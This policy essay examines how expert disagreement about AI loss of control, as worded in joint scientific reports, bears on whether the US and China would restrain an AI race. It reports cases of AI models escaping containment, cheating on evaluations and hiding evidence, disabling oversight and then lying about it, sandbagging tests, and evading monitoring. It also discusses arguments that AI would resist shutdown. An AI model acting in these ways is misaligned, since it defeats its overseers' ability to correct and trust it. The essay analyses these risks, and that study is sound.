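# Expert disagreement over AI loss of control and its effect on restraint between rival states

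## Why agreement about a shared danger might restrain rival states

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a field of rivalry. In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in such a race. A country might lose the race, or the race might lead to war. Strategists know both dangers from earlier arms races. The third danger, which is new, is that people might lose control of the AI, which would hurt the winner along with everyone else.

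If the leaders in Washington and Beijing each believed that humans could lose control of AI, and each knew that the other believed it, both would have a selfish reason to slow down. But prominent researchers disagree about whether loss of control is plausible, and the scientific assessments that experts write for governments openly report this disagreement.

### What counts as losing control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The difficulty of regaining control distinguishes it from ordinary malfunction. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent or a software agent that loses track of a long task has malfunctioned, but someone can switch it off and repair it. Loss of control in the strict sense would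 require a system with far greater capabilities, used in ways that defeat the people overseeing it.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the incident the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. OpenAI paused training, strengthened its safeguards and largely resumed. The failure was serious, but it doesn't meet the definition of loss of control because the company regained control with losses it could bear.

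Misuse differs from loss of control in that the problem lies with the user. When a criminal uses an AI system to write malware, the system does what the criminal wants. The two can overlap, because a person could deliberately set a system loose, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts as one route to losing control. The more common worry about loss of control is a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Such a system might hide its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals.

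Loss of control could also be gradual, without any system breaking out or anyone being defeated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes competition pushing people to hand over one decision after another until they are no longer in control, even though each individual system behaves as its users intend. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and mostly leave it out of their chapter on the subject. Researchers can easily misunderstand each other when they use "loss of control" for both the sudden and the gradual version.

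### Restraint by threat and restraint by shared fate

A state shows restraint when it slows, limits or forgoes a step in AI development that it could take. Shared-fate deterrence is restraint that rests on each rival's belief that the technology would harm both, whoever builds it, rather than on a threat of retaliation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost", one that falls on the developer and the rival alike. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every economically important domain.

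The best-known proposal for restraining an AI race relies on threats instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks dominance through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. Their actions could escalate from spying on the developers to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues do list loss of control among a rival's reasons for sabotage, since one state's accident would endanger all the others. But the state building the AI need not share that worry to be deterred. A government that thought uncontrollable AI was science fiction would still hold back if it expected an attack. Under shared-fate deterrence,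 the same government would press ahead, because only its own belief in the danger could restrain it.

Restraint therefore depends on what governments believe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats of sabotage are credible and would prefer the two powers to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also observes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality in any strategic balance. The relevant perceptions are state beliefs, meaning the working judgements on which a government's decision-makers act. These may differ from what its scientists or its public think.

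In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the sabotage argument using credences, the probabilities he gives to its claims. He gives about 70% to the claim that China would expect to be near-totally disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60% to the claim that China would then attack American AI projects, and 60% to the claim that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that the whole mechanism works.

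People who agree on the size of a risk can also disagree about whether to take it. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with an AI race, in which they think officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

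*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example of how a state's decision to build superintelligence can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system anyway, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. If it counts only the risk of these disasters, the United States builds, because abstaining is twice as risky. If the chance that China builds were 5% instead of 20%, abstaining would be safer, even though the US estimate of the technology's danger had not changed.

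Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. Both sides do best if both hold back, but if one races, the other does better to race too. To judge what China will do, American officials need to estimate how dangerous Chinese officials think the technology is, which makes their estimate a second-order belief (a belief about what someone else believes). In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave his view of China as the reason not to pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

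Two governments could both fear the technology and still end up racing if each thought the other would take the risk. Restraint would be most secure with common knowledge, meaning that each side knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues also call for common knowledge, but of each side's readiness to sabotage. Shared-fate deterrence would require common knowledge of the danger itself, and a danger that experts dispute is much harder to make common knowledge than a threat that a government can simply announce.

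### From researchers to rival leaders

Researchers' judgements about loss of control reach heads of government indirectly. On the most direct path, experts from many countries put those judgements into a joint scientific assessment for governments to share. Officials read it and brief their leader, who then decides. The rival government then has to work out what that leader believes.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the leading example of a joint report. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominating countries it lists include China but not the United States, although American academics are among its writers and senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it,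 so a government can nominate a panel member without committing itself to any belief about the danger.

Disagreement can break this chain at every link. Suppose one respected researcher puts the chance of losing control of a planned system at one in five, and another, equally respected, puts it near zero. There is no longer a single judgement to pass on, so the joint report includes both views. An official with one page to fill summarises this as "experts disagree". The president, who has heard all month from people worried about falling behind, takes that to mean "unproven" and approves the system. The rival leader is convinced of the danger, but has seen the same report, guesses correctly how the president took it, and approves a competing system. The last link could have failed even if the others had held. If the president had been thoroughly alarmed, the rival would still have had little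 way to tell except from a report that could be read either way.

The American and Chinese governments have little evidence of each other's beliefs. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent told Mint, in *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, that its aims include sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen that November, Xi Jinping urged that they work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, cited in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes.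 But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) points out that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, and it concerned the use of AI by armed forces, a narrower matter than losing control of a frontier system. Donald Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and a Chinese official could infer little from these remarks about what the American government believes.

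Even if both states fear losing control of AI, that fear may not restrain them both. The Center for American Progress thinks that the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest risk of uncontrollable AI in an American company rushing out a model, and believes its own laboratories are under control. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, Beijing has reason to want American restraint and little reason to restrain itself, because shared-fate deterrence requires each side to fear its own AI as well as its rival's. Chinese writers also define "loss of control" in several ways, so two delegations could endorse the phrase and mean different things by it. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

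### Four kinds of disagreement

The words "experts disagree" can cover quite different quarrels, and not all of them threaten restraint in the same way.

Experts disagree about whether loss of control can happen. Bengio and colleagues cite some sceptics who argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, and others who argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A leader who accepts either argument sees no shared danger. Disagreement about how likely loss of control is leaves more room for shared concern, because two people can both think it possible even if their probability estimates differ a hundredfold.

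Experts also differ on how bad the outcome would be. The scenarios vary widely in severity, and some experts take human extinction seriously as the worst case. Uncertainty about severity is called impact uncertainty, while threshold uncertainty is about the point in AI development at which a catastrophe would be set off. Severity can change a decision even when everyone agrees on the odds. Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm relative to the value of winning the race safely. If the harm is twice that value, the expected loss is 0.3 times the value of winning, which a determined government might accept. The expected loss rises to 1.5 times the value of winning if the harm is ten times as large as that value.

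People who share the fear of losing control of AI still disagree about what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest once its leaders believe that losing control would do enough harm. Mazarr favors resilience. A leader who heard them argue about remedies might wrongly conclude that the danger itself was in doubt.

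A "scientific consensus" is agreement among nearly all qualified experts on a stated proposition, so the phrase means little unless the proposition is specified. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rests partly on the claim of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that the world should address. Bengio and colleagues find that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. These claims are partly compatible, because people can agree that a threat deserves attention while disagreeing about how likely it is. But a researcher who finds loss of control implausible would presumably reject the treaty's claim.

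Would an honest record of this disagreement remove a reason rival states might have to restrain themselves? If restraint needs some agreement among experts, how much would be enough, and on which of these propositions?

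## The dispute among researchers over whether loss of control is plausible

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the neural-network research behind today's AI. Bengio and Hinton now warn that people could lose control of AI, but LeCun thinks the fear is overblown. The split was already public in June 2023, when LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto.

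The two camps also work together. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its senior advisers include Hinton, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long written about the control problem, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, one of the best-known sceptics. Narayanan's regular co-author Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

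### The case that people could lose control

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried, in the early decades of computing, that humans could lose control of machines. The philosopher Leonard Dung set out a modern version of the argument in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI* (2024). Dung argues that people could build AI this century that is capable of disempowering humanity, and that competition will lead someone to build it. He reasons that some of these systems will have the wrong goals, because giving them the right ones is hard. Those systems would then try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help them achieve many of the wrong goals they might have. A sceptic can reject the argument by rejecting any one of these premises.

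The argument concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. To escape control, an agent would have to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing and stop people from shutting it down, in combination and in the real world. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no existing system could do this. Agents lost track of longer tasks, and they could not reliably copy themselves onto rented computers, partly because they failed cloud companies' identity checks. The case for worry is that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their containment and attacked Hugging Face.

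A capable agent must also have the wrong goals to become dangerous in this way. "Goal" here means a consistent tendency in a system's behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. Developers can't simply write goals into a modern AI system, so they reward good behaviour in training and hope that the tendency they want forms. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training scores could not have revealed the mistake, because reaching that spot had always meant getting the coin. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

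Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, expect a superintelligent system's goals to depart from its training in ways that are hard to foresee, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies heavily on this claim. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to seek out energy-rich food. Humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, an outcome they consider just as hard to foresee. The analogy is imperfect, since developers can inspect and retrain a model during development and evolution could not do the same with humans.

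A system with slightly wrong goals might resist its makers, rather than just do its job badly, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even with no instinct for survival. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, or to escaping supervision. Hinton said in 2025 that sufficiently smart agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control.

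LeCun objected in 2019 that the drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution and need not be built into machines. Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee is a good answer, because the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival drive, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Still, the example shows only that avoiding shutdown would be useful. A system that pursues its goals only for the length of one task, or that has an equally strong tendency to accept correction, might never act on that reason. The experimental evidence is suggestive. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done, although such a forceful instruction makes the result less surprising.

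The last step is that people might fail to notice the problem in time. Leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced written reasoning about whether to do badly on purpose so that it would be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that early attempts to detect and reduce such behaviour have made it rarer without eliminating it, and that penalising it can teach a model to evade monitoring. If so, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and it becomes weaker as models get better at detecting tests.

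People who accept the whole argument still differ in how pessimistic they are. Bengio thinks very capable AI might be built safely by separating the ability to predict from the ability to act. Such a system would answer questions without pursuing goals, and could help supervise riskier agents. Russell has proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their MIRI colleague Aaron Scher was milder, telling TVW, Washington state's public affairs broadcaster, that he was concerned superintelligent AI built with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. A government that agreed with Bengio might limit autonomous agents and keep building other AI, whereas one that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would want to stop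 altogether.

### The case that they will not

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models lead to the kind of system that could escape control. He argues that because they learn to predict text, they lack a working model of the physical world and plan poorly in it, and that making them bigger won't fix this. This objection applies only to language models. LeCun has long proposed a different kind of AI, which would predict the consequences of its actions and plan towards objectives, and this sounds closer to the agents that worry Bengio than a chatbot does. He answers that engineers would build guardrails into the objectives, so the system could only choose plans that respected them. His confidence therefore depends on people's ability to specify the right objectives, which Russell and Bengio doubt.

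Mitchell questions the idea of intelligence behind the worry. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she criticised the idea of a machine clever enough to outwit humanity yet foolish enough to pursue a goal too literally. In the minds we know about, intelligence is bound up with common sense, emotion and culture, and she sees no evidence that anyone could separate them. She is also unimpressed by demonstrations of deceptive chatbots. In *Why AI Chatbots Lie to Us*, a 2025 column for *Science*, she argued that models deceive because they learn to play roles from their training text and developers then reward them for pleasing people. Someone who fears loss of control can accept this explanation, because an agent playing the part of a saboteur on a company's servers still does damage.

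Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions remained in charge. They expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, but deny that capability turns into power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, unless people let it. Humans are biologically much the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because of their tools. Since AI is one of those tools, they compare AI alone with people using AI, and doubt that it would have much of an advantage over them.

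Narayanan and Kapoor picture a causal chain from capability to power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power, so they try to ensure that it has good goals when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that chess is a poor guide to what AI will do elsewhere, because speed matters so much in it. In many real-world tasks, they think, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and humans are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A chatbot that talked someone into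 giving £20 to charity would not count for much, since people often do that anyway. Their case would be damaged if either prediction clearly failed. For example, a machine that could talk people into harming themselves would be much harder to keep from gaining power.

Narayanan and Kapoor see controlling AI as ordinary engineering. They would use methods already common elsewhere, such as fail-safes on machines, circuit breakers in trading systems, and limiting each program's access to what it needs. They would add monitoring, reversible actions, and simple, reliable systems that supervise more capable ones. They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

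The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control can be enough without alignment. The engineering view is weakest on deception. The thieving robot fails early because it behaves badly when the stakes are low, but a system that could recognise low-stakes trials might behave well in all of them and then be trusted with higher stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Defenders can look inside the model, use other AI systems to catch it and put safeguards around it. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right, but this depends on detection improving faster than concealment, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure whether it is.

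Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy goal is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and recover from it. They want governments to protect infrastructure, build early-warning systems and require companies to report incidents, all of which would help whichever camp is right. They also favour releasing open models and spreading AI among many developers, but they admit that these policies suit normal technology and could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting AI to a few developers has the opposite problem, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a single line of defence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why a middle ground is hard to find.

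Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues against restriction. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and adversaries can match the leading systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth by default and that the US government has done little to improve resilience, but they are writing mainly about misuse. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would also help against a rogue AI, provided that it was not much more capable than a human attacker with the same tools. Researchers disagree about whether that would be the case.

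### Whether a probability of catastrophe can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe that is reliable enough to use in a cost-benefit analysis. A standard analysis would count a tenth of a disaster's harm against any policy that carried a 10% chance of causing it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no precise model, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude.

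Narayanan and Kapoor have two further objections to the calculation. The first is that the effects of each policy are uncertain too, and restricting AI might even make a catastrophe more likely. The second is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has a professional stake in the question, but there is a good case for her view. A government that refuses to estimate the risk and does nothing is still acting as though the risk were small. Officials also seldom need an exact figure, because they can usually decide by knowing whether the risk is high enough to make a policy worthwhile.

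A safeguard that costs 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and halves the chance of one would be worth having if the catastrophe is more than 2% likely. Experts whose estimates run from 0.1% to 20% will disagree about whether to adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates can't settle the matter. A second safeguard that costs a thousandth as much and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only a twentieth would be worth having at any probability above 0.02%, so all of these experts should support it. Unreliable estimates are therefore a serious problem for expensive policies but a small one for cheap precautions. They are likely to be a serious problem for restraint between rival states, since each state would be giving up a possible lead.

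Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving a whole class of risks low priority on these grounds. Astronomers had years to take their measurements, and competition between countries couldn't make the asteroid arrive sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that concrete evidence about AI may come too late.

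### The works cited for each side

Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. The two lists are less evenly matched than these counts suggest.

Dung's argument is one of the six. Another is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), in which Bengio, Hinton and many co-authors warned that unchecked AI development could end in human extinction, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who would be responsible, and includes disasters for which no single actor is to blame. The other works give weaker support. In the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether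 AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not rule it out, but concluded that it would be immensely difficult. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews possible causes of human extinction in general, and Lavazza and Vilaça write mainly about the ethics of extinction.

None of the four works on the other side contains a technical argument that people will keep control. In *AI and the Falling Sky* (2024), Jecker and colleagues caution that looking at existential risk in isolation can push other ethical problems aside. Westerstrand and colleagues analyse how the risk is presented in public statements. The other two works are studies of scepticism. In one of them, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose scepticism and sort sceptical views by the type of error they see in them.

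The last of the four, *Examining Popular Arguments against AI Existential Risk* (2026), is the most useful. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct and assess three common sceptical arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger lies in human failings, and that people will have many opportunities to step in before a catastrophe. The third, which they call the argument from checkpoints for intervention, is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual trust. But Bengio and colleagues don't cite Narayanan and Kapoor, LeCun or Mitchell at this point, so a government adviser who followed up the references would miss the strongest sceptical case.

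### Which premise each side rejects

LeCun and Mitchell disagree with Bengio about future capabilities. They doubt that present methods will lead to a system with the general competence it would need to escape control, and each new feat by a language model is some evidence against that view. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptics, but they already expect capabilities to keep rising, so such feats are much weaker evidence against their position. To change their minds, they would need to see evidence that AI systems were acquiring power that people hadn't meant to give them, or had become far more effective than people working with AI.

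Everyone in the dispute about behavioural propensities accepts that models sometimes produce deceptive outputs. They disagree about how far laboratory results will carry over to much more capable systems. Bengio, Hinton and Russell fear that such behaviour will become more consistent and harder to detect as systems get better at pursuing goals. Mitchell thinks that researchers read too much into it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to deal with it as they find it. Bengio and colleagues say that there is not enough evidence to tell how far the results will carry over.

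The risk from deploying an AI depends on how important the systems it can affect are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Researchers disagree about how careful people will be with these choices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be careful. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk assessment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also note that among four self-driving car companies, the safer ones did better commercially. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

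Bengio and colleagues see stronger pressure in the other direction. Deployers who expect a lasting advantage from moving first may cut back on slow or costly safeguards, even in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure and AI research itself. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. An AI developer can also use a new agent in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it.

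Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. They argue that civilian AI accidents mainly hurt the country that allows them, so they see no straightforward reason to expect an arms race between countries. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off the kind of race that nuclear weapons did. If they are right, each government has its own reason to be careful, but shared-fate deterrence would be weak, because one state's accident would not be a disaster for its rival. Their optimism is hardest to apply to armed forces, where a government in a race might be most tempted to give AI dangerous permissions.

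Sceptics about extinction still accept that lesser failures could be serious. Narayanan and Kapoor say a misbehaving agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, though they think the real problem would be letting one company's agent control so much. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy. LeCun, quoted in TVW, calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. These dangers involve people using AI to gain power over others, so they fall outside the definition of loss of control, even though most of the public might feel that it had lost control.

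In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three researchers who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. The two sides disagree about whether AI will radically transform the world within a decade. But they agree that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that governments should prevent AI systems from improving themselves without outside monitoring.

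## How joint scientific reports word the disagreement

Since 2024, researchers on both sides of this dispute have worked on joint reports for governments, and each time they have had to find wording about loss of control that could appear under all their names. That wording has changed from one report to the next, partly because of new evidence and partly because the writers were asking a slightly different question or working under different rules. An official comparing two reports could easily mistake differences of the second kind for experts changing their minds.

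### From three camps to two

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared six months later with contributions from 75 experts. According to the report, some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a middle group considered it a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

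The writers called the question "highly contentious" and said they couldn't settle it because there was no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control was, or when AI would acquire the capabilities needed for it. They attributed disagreement about AI's emerging risks to different expectations about how society would respond, whether those responses would work, and how fast AI would improve. They also distinguished loss of control from catastrophe, pointing out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

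The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept the three camps but changed the middle group's "low-likelihood" risk to a "modest-likelihood" one. It also added a time limit, describing opinion on loss of control "within the next several years".

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varied greatly, but they dropped the middle group and described two camps, divided over whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. They also added the sentence that traces the disagreement to capabilities, behaviour and deployment. The middle group probably still exists, but people who give loss of control a small chance and take that chance seriously are now counted with those who find the extreme outcomes plausible.

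The wording has changed enough from year to year that an expert could move between camps without changing her opinion. She might think that people will probably lose control of some AI system around 2045, though not before 2035, and that humanity would survive it. Under the 2024 wording, she belongs with those who think loss of control is likely. The 2025 wording covers only the next several years, which puts her with those who think it implausible. Under the 2026 wording, she counts as a sceptic because she doesn't expect extinction. The sentences describing the camps also don't give their sizes, so "some" could mean three researchers or half the field.

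The reports are firmer about existing systems. The 2024 and 2025 summaries use an identical sentence to report a "broad consensus" that AI at the time was not capable enough for people to lose control of it. Bengio and colleagues made a similar judgement in 2026. This is the clearest agreement in the series, but it is of limited use to a government considering restraint, because that government has to decide about the next system.

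Agreement about current systems also goes out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2025 noted modest advances in several abilities that loss of control would probably require, including breaking into computer systems and evading human oversight. After the text was completed on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI released test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently. In a note under his own name, he told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team assessed the risks. He wrote that the results could neither confirm nor rule out major new dangers.

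### What the United Nations panel added

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, with 40 members drawn from every UN region. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance.

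The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, it found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and growing evidence of cases in which they had. This finding concerns what science can show, whereas a description of camps reports what experts believe. A sceptic could accept it without becoming more worried, because companies already manage employees without a scientific guarantee that they will follow instructions.

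The panel also described the problem of timing differently. In 2025 and again in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma" with risks on both sides. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits may leave society exposed. The panel's summary of its preliminary report mentions only the second risk, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A government could reasonably read this as a stronger case for precaution, although the panel had not claimed that loss of control was any more likely.

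On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the brief's definition of loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ...". In February, Bengio and colleagues had defined the term much more narrowly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

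The July attack did not meet the February definition, but under the panel's definition someone could argue that it was loss of control while it lasted. The panel didn't argue this. It called the incident a warning of one possible route to losing control, and used the phrase "severe loss of control" for the outcome it could not predict. But an American official using one document and a Chinese official using the other could agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about whether people had already lost control of an AI system.

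The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quote its sentence on expert opinion in their critique, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Some experts find "human marginalisation or extinction" plausible, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and no reliable estimate exists. As in February, the wording describes two camps that disagree about extreme outcomes.

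The panel said it did not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. It also found that stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control AI agents even today. In 2024 and 2025, the agreed view was that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape control. The panel did not directly contradict this, since it used a looser definition and looked at newer systems, but its brief is much less reassuring.

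The panel was more definite about misalignment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage that distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. An AI system that gives a wrong answer through ignorance improves as it becomes more competent. But if its goal conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning can make things worse by helping it reach that goal. The panel presented OpenAI's agents as a documented example because they had tried, without being asked, to cheat in an evaluation and hide the evidence.

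Tucker and colleagues dispute this reading. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal. They see this as a failure of corporate oversight, and say liability law already gives governments grounds to act without relying on a disputed story about catastrophe. They also accuse the panel of treating the agents' written notes as evidence of humanlike motives, despite the brief's disclaimer that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour.

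Tucker and colleagues have a point about emphasis. The panel's press release names the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it calls the agents' adoption of their own goals the graver concern. Tucker's group also object that the sentence about divided experts only looks neutral, because the panel uses it to justify concern. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same premise, that nobody has a reliable estimate, but conclude that governments should not base costly policies on one, so the premise doesn't settle the matter for either side.

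The panel has labelled the brief an advance unedited version and promised updates. As of early October 2026, the panel had published only the first version and no dissenting note from any member.

### Statements that begin from agreement

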